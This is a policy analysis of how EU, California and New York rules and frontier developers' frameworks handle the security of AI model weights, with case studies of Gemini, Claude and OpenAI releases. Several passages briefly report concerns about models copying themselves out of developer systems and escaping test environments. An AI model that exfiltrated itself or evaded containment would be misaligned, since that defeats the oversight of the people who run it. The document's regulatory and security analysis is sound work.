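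Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has terms that could work for a security review. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A security reviewer working under that rule would depend heavily on access to the logs. If an engineer said that colleagues approved every request without reading it, the reviewer could check the logs for approvals granted within seconds and publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation.

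## What laws and official codes require

Governments can demand answers from developers and impose fines, whereas invited outside reviewers see only what a developer chooses to show them. None of the main laws and codes requires a particular RAND or Google security level for model weights. The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum. Its code of practice lists concrete protections and exempts only models less capable than one that anyone can download. California and New York let large developers write their own security policies and penalise them for not following those policies. A company that uses a broad security exception in its own policy may therefore have complied fully.

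### The European security commitment

The EU's AI Act requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyber attacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Companies don't have to sign the Code. They can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

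Commitment 6 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers theft of the weights. It applies throughout a model's life, including during training, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Selling access to the model online doesn't end the duty. A developer that has signed goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the model is exempt because a more capable one is free to download.
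2. It sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its security should stop.
3. It puts the Code's listed protections in place, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

The Security Goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. Google's Level 2+ is also meant to address the first two. But the Code doesn't specify how capable these attackers are. A lone hacker with $10,000 and a criminal group with $1 million are both outside attackers, so a developer could set its goal at either. It would have to justify a low goal to the AI Office, because the Code requires the goal to reflect the model's capabilities.

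The list of protections is more specific than the goal:

| Objective | Examples from the Code |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable storage, regular software updates |
| Protecting stored weights | A register of every place that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with the keys kept in hardware |
| Controlling access | A check of access rights at least every six months, limits on how fast data can leave, fewer people with direct access to the weights |
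| Stopping insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models that might copy themselves out |
| Testing the security | Frequent simulated attacks, tests of staff integrity, outside reviews if the company lacks the expertise |

The Code's list includes limited access and hardened software, the two insider protections missing from Google's examples for 2+. A model protected only by the measures in those examples might therefore fall short of the Code, although Google may do more than the examples show.

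A developer can replace a measure listed in the Code with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, it could keep encryption keys in a different kind of secure hardware from the chip the Code names. It could not justify leaving the keys unprotected by citing competitors' practice or the cost of protection, because unprotected keys would not keep anyone from reading the weights. The Code's allowance is much narrower than Google's adequacy judgement, which doesn't require a replacement for the missing control.

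The Code is looser in other respects. Some objectives require "prevention", but others require only "reduction of the risk", and a company could argue that a small reduction is enough. Several measures apply only "as appropriate". Developers may also introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. That makes sense early in training, when the weights are worth little to a thief, but it would be a poor reason for weak protection once a model had reached a dangerous capability.

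### When a better model is already public

In the first step, the Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with downloadable weights. This exemption is the Code's version of the argument for matching comparable models.

The Code's comparison is narrower than Google's in two ways. The other model has to be public, so a closed competitor with poor security doesn't count. The developer's own model also has to be less capable than the public one, whereas Google only requires similar capabilities.

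The Code doesn't specify which capabilities have to be inferior. The better reading is that the model must be inferior in every dangerous capability that matters, because the Code tells signatories to interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. On a looser reading, a developer could call a model inferior overall and leave it unprotected because it does worse than a public model on most tasks, even if it is better at planning a cyber attack.

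For the leading closed models, the exemption has little effect at first because open models lag behind them by some months. Suppose a company released a model in January and a better open one appeared in August. Under this commitment, the company would then no longer have to protect the January weights. It would save little if its newer models ran on the same servers, since it would still have to secure those servers.

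The Code's second comparison, for "similarly safe or safer" models, is easy to confuse with the exemption. It relieves a developer of some outside evaluations and reporting but not of the security commitment. The developer must know the other model well, and the Code presumes this only for the developer's own models and those whose weights and other necessary details it can examine. A closed competitor's model is therefore hard to use. A developer can use one of its own earlier models, but that model must have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

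A developer has to justify this second comparison to the AI Office. The Code does not separately require the developer to justify the exemption for models weaker than a public one, though the developer would probably have to mention it when explaining why the model's overall risk is acceptable.

### The acceptance decision

Under Commitment 4, developers must define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how they will use those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also describe in advance, at least in outline, the security each tier would need. They must then add a safety margin to allow for errors in their tests and for protections that fail.

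A signatory to the Code promises to develop, sell or use a model "only" if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, improve the protections and assess the risk again. The Code's wording is stricter than that of Google's framework, which does not use "only" for weight security. A larger gap remains, because the company still chooses what counts as acceptable and the Code sets no numerical limit.

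The acceptance test covers only risk and has no provision for benefits that outweigh it. A signatory could not justify publishing a dangerous model's weights by benefits alone, although Google's open-release condition would allow this. Publishing the weights would end the duty to secure them, but the developer would first have to find the risk acceptable with the weights available to everyone.

In the earlier example, a model has accelerated AI research and Google protects its weights at level 2+ instead of level 3. This would not in itself breach the Code, because the Code doesn't require level 3. Google would have to show that its controls achieved the listed objectives and that the risk of theft was acceptable with a safety margin. Weak security at other companies might affect Google's estimate of that risk, but would not excuse a missing control.

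### The report to the AI Office

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report. For weight security, the report has to include:

- the Security Goal and all the protections in place;
- how those protections meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's;
- a justification for every alternative to a listed measure;
- any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows;
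- why the overall risk is acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would change that.

Google's own framework doesn't require a written case like this one for a security exception. The AI Office receives this document without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A developer normally submits the report by the time it puts the model on the market. But if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version and delay the rest by up to 15 business days. The interim version must justify accepting the risk but need not describe the security measures, so the AI Office might not read about them until three weeks after release. A company that uses a model only internally may not have to submit a report at all.

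After release, developers update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They update it sooner if something undermines the original justification, which can include an incident involving a similar model. If someone steals the weights, or a model copies itself outside the developer's systems, the developer must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

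### The Commission's powers and its first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can require developers to hand over documents and other information needed to show that they comply. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. It can also order specific measures. The maximum fine for deficient safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

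For weight security, the power to demand information probably matters more than the power to evaluate models, since testing a model reveals little about how well its weights are protected. The Commission first demanded information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but the press had reported them by the 26th.) Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

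The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. These questions also cover how the two companies have since changed their security practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible. Neither account mentions a finding about how well any company protects its weights.

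Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report them. If the Commission can miss an attack on another company's systems, it could more easily miss a weak access control that nobody has yet exploited. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises, including three civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

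### California: a duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, is the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

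The law doesn't say how good that security has to be, so a company could satisfy this requirement by accurately describing modest protections. The company can also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such redactions are sensible, but they may hide what a reader would need to judge the protections.

SB 53 is stricter once a company has made a promise. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation therefore depends on the framework's wording. The table lists three possible wordings for a company that releases a model at level 2+ when its framework names level 3.

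| What the framework promises | Does the release comply? | What the attorney general could examine |
|---|---|---|
| No release below level 3 | No | The security level at release |
| No release below level 3, unless the company judges its existing security adequate | Yes, if the company made that judgement | Whether it really made the judgement |
| No release below level 3, unless a competitor has released a similar model with weaker protection and the company announces the change | Only if both conditions hold | The evidence about the competitor, and the announcement |

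The second wording resembles Google's exception and the third is a simplified form of OpenAI's. The model and its security are identical in all three cases, but only the first company has clearly broken the law. An attorney general who disagreed with the second company's judgement would have trouble proving a violation, because the framework requires only the company's own assessment.

The rule on false statements helps a little, because it would bar the second company from claiming that its weights met level 3. But the company could truthfully say that it had followed its framework, and most readers would probably take that to mean the weights were at the recommended level. Whether that statement was misleading might depend on what else the company had disclosed.

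A law of this kind can also discourage precise promises. A company risks a penalty if it commits to level 3 by a fixed date and is a week late, but it risks very little if it promises only "appropriate" security. But the law also makes every large developer publish the wording of its commitments, so customers, researchers and legislators can see how broad an exception is before anyone uses it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues for stronger requirements than SB 53's. The advocacy group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, which New York has since replaced, a court could have considered whether level 2+ was reasonable,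 regardless of what the company's framework allowed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes "in detail" how they secure unreleased weights. California's law requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" the subjects its framework covers, so New York may get more detailed descriptions, but neither law sets a minimum level of security.

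Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which a large developer could pay without much difficulty. As in California, a company is liable if it breaks its own framework, so a broad exception in the framework has the same effect as it does there.

A company could also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public might not learn of a lower security level until a month after the company adopted it. Google might not need to publish a lower level this way, because its framework already says that the recommended levels can change. It could argue that lowering one applies the framework rather than modifying it.

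New York's definition of catastrophic risk limits one form of comparison with competitors. It excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in similar form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore disregard information because it is in a textbook, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides it. This resembles a pre-AI baseline, but it affects which risks a developer has to assess, not how well it has to guard the weights.

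The Act is weaker on reporting theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of model weights counts as such an incident by itself only if it results in death or injury. A company might not have to report a theft to New York until someone had been hurt, when the warning would be far less useful. The EU Code requires a report whether or not anyone has used the stolen model.

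New York gets some information about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary covering the research model at 2+ could reach the state before any release. But an assessment of internal use might focus on what the model does and leave out who could steal it.

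Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which could add a regular check that the other two state laws lack. How much an audit reveals about a security exception depends on what the auditor has to assess. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would have to pass a release that the framework allowed. If the auditor also has to report the actual state of the controls, they could tell readers that the security of the weights was below the recommended level, even if the company had broken no rule.

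California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which could make it easier to find qualified and independent ones. The registry would not by itself give auditors access to a company's servers or a security level to check against.

### The instruments compared

| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight security | A list of objectives and measures, but no numbered level | None; the developer describes its own practices | None; the developer describes its own practices in detail |
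| Permitted exception | Models inferior to a downloadable one; alternatives that achieve the same objective | Whatever the developer's framework allows | Whatever the developer's framework allows |
| Disclosure | Full report to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Published framework, with redactions | Published framework, with redactions; regular summaries to the state on internal use |
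| Who can check | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models | The attorney general, after a suspected violation | A state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

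## What developers have done when models reached their thresholds

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a model that had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold with a security requirement. Google said in 2025 that its weights were already secure enough, and later concluded that the model had been below the threshold. Anthropic narrowed its security standard a few days before applying it. OpenAI delayed some of its work in 2026 until it had new controls in place. None of the three developers announced that it was proceeding under a security exception in these cases. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model of autumn 2026, is harder to classify because Google said only that it could not rule out the model "approaching" two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

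### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of thought at once. Under version 2.0 of Google's framework, which was current at the time, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific protocols, and so substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

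Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think beat Google's previous best model on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry. Fifteen experts, seven of them from outside the company, worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that it would help substantially more than web search with some steps. Other outside testers found that its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on but occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice.

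Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and it could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). Google released the model with additional safeguards against misuse, including an automated system that flagged conversations for people to review.

Google wrote a single sentence about weight security, saying that its protections were "already" aligned with RAND's SL2, the level it called "required" for this CCL. "Required" is stronger than the framework's usual "recommended", which suggests that Google did not regard the level as optional. But Google had met the level before the tests began, so it did not have to add protections, and the security test changed very little the first time a Gemini model might have reached a CCL.

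Google gave no evidence for the claim. The model card has several pages on weapons-related tests, with scores and the number of experts, but no result from an attempt to copy the weights. Google also wrote that it based its internal safety case on the misuse safeguards and the results of attacks on them, so the safety case probably did not cover theft.

According to the card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch and made release decisions. Google's current framework is less specific, referring only to an "appropriate governance function".

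Google now recommends security level 2+ at the CBRN threshold, so a model that reached it with weights secured only at SL2 would need a security exception. But Google has also changed the definition of the threshold, and Deep Think might not come close to the new one.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the redefined threshold

Three months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CBRN threshold. It did not describe the analysis. The precaution was still reasonable, because Google could not have known this in August.

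Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, so no recommended security level applied to it. It did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which Deep Think had reached, although it scored higher than Deep Think on a laboratory skills benchmark and about the same on a virology benchmark.

This is partly because Google had changed how it measured the danger. Version 3.0 of the framework introduced the current definition of the CBRN threshold, which requires added expected harm on a severe scale. Google said this definition was better calibrated to real-world harm. A model can give more detailed answers than its predecessor and still add little harm if attackers could have found most of the same information online.

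Google had further evidence from experts who red-teamed Gemini 3 Pro. They found that the model mainly saved time and rarely gave complete instructions. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with help from either language models or the internet alone. The trial used an earlier Gemini model, and Google did not report the trial's figures.

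Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the new definition and how much from the new evidence. Google could have separated the two by also assessing Gemini 3 Pro against the old definition. The difference matters for weight security because the recommended level depends entirely on the model's classification. If a company redefines a threshold so that a model falls below it, the model no longer needs an exception, regardless of how well it is secured.

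Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the cyber threshold. It solved 11 of Google's 12 hardest existing challenges, up from 6 for the previous generation, and this put it above the alert threshold. In preliminary results from 13 new challenges, each simulating a multi-stage attack, it completed none, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

That conclusion is plausible, but the cyber CCL concerns how much a model helps human attackers, while the new challenges test whether it can complete attacks on its own. A skilled attacker could take over where the model gets stuck, so a score of 0 out of 13 is stronger evidence against reliable automation of these attacks than against substantial help. Google itself considers partial automation a way to make attacks cheaper, and it asked cybersecurity experts to review the results before deciding.

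Google found Gemini 3 Pro below its other thresholds too. In a study with 610 participants, the model influenced people more than printed arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Gemini 3 Pro also scored well below the alert threshold on a set of machine learning research tasks. Google argued that a model with such low scores was unlikely to be speeding up AI progress much, which is what the ML R&D acceleration CCL covers.

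Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro's weight security lists access management, physical security, simulated attacks and threat detection, but gives no security level. The description would fit a model at SL2 about as well as one at 2+. The framework did not call for a level because no CCL applied. But Google's published account of this launch gives outsiders less information about weight security than the single sentence about Deep Think.

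### How Google classified Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. According to thezvi, who quotes the executive summary of the safety report, the main finding is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological risks, or the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

"Approaching" is an awkward word here, because Google's conditions for accepting risk depend on whether a model has reached a threshold. There are two likely readings:

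- Google may mean that Argon might already be at the two CCLs. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it described a category for such models, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and said it would "mitigate accordingly". The natural security level for Argon would then be 2+.
- Google may mean that Argon has crossed the alert thresholds but is probably still below the CCLs. It would then need a response plan, but no recommended security level would apply yet.

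The first reading is closer to how Google treated Deep Think, and the second is closer to the literal wording. thezvi, who regularly works through these documents, found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing", so most outsiders will not be able to tell whether level 2+ applies.

Google's public statements around the launch do not establish whether Argon's security met the recommended level. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas in which the company wanted stronger safeguards before a wide release: misuse, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which models run. Stronger isolation could make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, but none of the four areas is about people stealing the weights. In the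 part of the executive summary that thezvi quotes, Google says it has added mitigations in response to Argon's capabilities but does not give a security level.

These statements don't show whether the security of Argon's weights is below 2+ or whether Google relied on an exception. Google may have met or exceeded that level, and a company can have good reasons to leave security details out of a product announcement.

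### How Google staged Argon's release

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google released Argon in stages, starting with selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan were to get access next, followed by everyone else. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* quotes Google as saying it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

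The defenders received Argon without its cyber guardrails because Google wanted them to use the model's full ability to find and repair flaws. Google said Argon had already found a flaw that other frontier models had missed, in software used by hospitals worldwide. This early access somewhat supports Google's case for recommending only level 2+ at the cyber threshold, since that case relies on defenders being able to respond to a theft.

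An attacker could also get at Argon's dangerous abilities without stealing the weights, by taking over a trusted defender's account and using the model without guardrails. Google could close the account once it noticed, whereas it could not recover stolen weights. But even perfect weight security would not prevent this misuse, which depends on how well Google vets the defenders and how well they protect their accounts.

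Google published its main public account of Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, almost two weeks after the launch. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the latest update to Argon's model card. A delay of that length is less worrying for a small release to vetted users than it would be for a public one.

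### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic had faced much the same uncertainty about a model in May 2025. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a security standard for model weights and a deployment standard. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The tests included trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3. This required Anthropic to bring a stricter security standard into force, which Google did not have to do for Deep Think.

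About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed that standard. ASL-3 security was meant to protect the weights against most attackers outside government, but it already didn't require protection against insiders working for a state. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also dropped the requirement for "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request more access.

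Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because the company had not said how many employees had such access. He also noted that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the standard no longer covered what that employee could do, it might also protect less well against criminal groups.

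There is a reasonable case for the change. An engineer who works with the weights every day is among the hardest attackers to stop, and people with only basic technical training seem unlikely to recruit one. But an engineer with a grievance could act alone and publish the weights, a threat that RAND expects SL3 to address.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. The company may have noticed only while preparing for ASL-3 that the standard's wording covered more insiders than it had intended.

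### Changing a standard and invoking an exception

When Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, the effect was much the same as if Google had lowered a recommended level. Anthropic could truthfully say that Opus 4 had ASL-3 security. If it had instead announced an exception for some insiders, it would have been on record as not fully meeting the standard.

Redefining which insiders the standard covered also took a less demanding argument than using version 2.2's clause on competitors, which would have required Anthropic to point to a less careful developer.

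In one respect, though, changing the standard was more open. Anthropic publishes its policy, so critics could compare the two versions, and they did so within days. If Google privately judged its security adequate, there might be no changed text for anyone to notice, and the exception might never attract the suspicion that a public amendment just before a release does.

Google's redefinition of its CBRN threshold in September 2025 had a similar effect. Google changed what a model had to do before a recommended level applied, whereas Anthropic kept the threshold and reduced what its security had to cover. Both changes may have been improvements, but either kind can turn a shortfall into compliance, and a reader who looks only for declared exceptions would miss them.

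### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model must meet the company's High security standard.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month and treated its reasoning version as High too. It said in the system card that it protected its model weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outbound data, and had teams looking for intruders and dishonest employees. OpenAI described its methods in more detail than Google did in its sentence on Deep Think, but outsiders learn less about how strong the protection is because OpenAI named no security level or class of attacker.

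In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It designated the model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it that month. Of the decisions described here, the pause is the clearest example of missing controls delaying a developer's work. A company determined to avoid delay could have looked for a reason to call its existing controls adequate.

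The pause is weaker evidence about weight security, because the new requirements were mainly about containing the model. OpenAI also strengthened the encryption of the weights, but there is no published Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether security still fell short when it released Astra.

| Model | Threshold finding | Security level or standard | What the developer said about weight security | Decision |
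|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN CCL not ruled out; later found not reached | SL2 | Already aligned with SL2 | Released with added misuse safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | No CCL reached | None applied | General list of measures, no level | Released |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | "Approaching" the cyber and CBRN CCLs not ruled out | 2+ if treated as at a CCL | No level in the launch statements described above | Staged release, starting with vetted defenders |
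| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN threshold not ruled out | ASL-3, narrowed about a week before | New controls, including limits on outbound data | Released under ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | Treated as High in biology | OpenAI's High standard | For GPT-5, types of control but no level | Released with High safeguards |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | No published Critical standard for weights | Stronger encryption; new containment requirements | Some work paused, then released |

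### Why an exception could go unnoticed

These decisions cover only a few models, so another developer may have declared an exception for a model not discussed here. Even if nobody has, that would be weak evidence that developers never use exceptions.

Google has had few known occasions to use its exception. It introduced the adequacy judgement in September 2025, after releasing Deep Think, and Gemini 3 Pro was below every CCL. Argon is the first of the three models for which Google might have needed the exception. The lack of earlier declarations is therefore weak evidence of what Google would do with a model that had clearly reached a CCL and whose security was too weak.

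Some exceptions would involve models the public has never heard of. Google applies its security test to further development, so it could judge a model's security adequate during training and never release the model. In that case, it would have no product to announce and probably no model card to publish.

Accurate but general wording could also hide an exception. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment "in line with the risk acceptance criteria" of its framework, because the model had reached no CCL. But Google could accurately use the same words for a model whose weights were secured at the recommended level, or for one whose weaker security it had judged adequate.

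Developers can also publish safety documents late. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report, apparently breaking its public promises. Google published a model card some weeks after the release, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold, although this may have been a later version than the one first released. A short exception could begin and end before such a report came out.

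Companies can also have legitimate reasons to leave security details out of these reports. The voluntary commitments developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul allow them to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. A description of a missing security control could qualify on both grounds, since it would show a thief where to look. But a company, like an outside assessor, could usually publish the conclusion and withhold the details.

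A company's silence is stronger evidence that it has not used an exception if it would have been likely to announce one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has used an exception. If the company would announce one exception in ten, its silence should lower that estimate to about 28%. If it would announce nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 4%. These figures are invented, but Google is probably closer to the first case because it has no duty to announce an exception. OpenAI would be closer to the second if its marginal risk provision covers weight security, since it would then have to acknowledge the change publicly.
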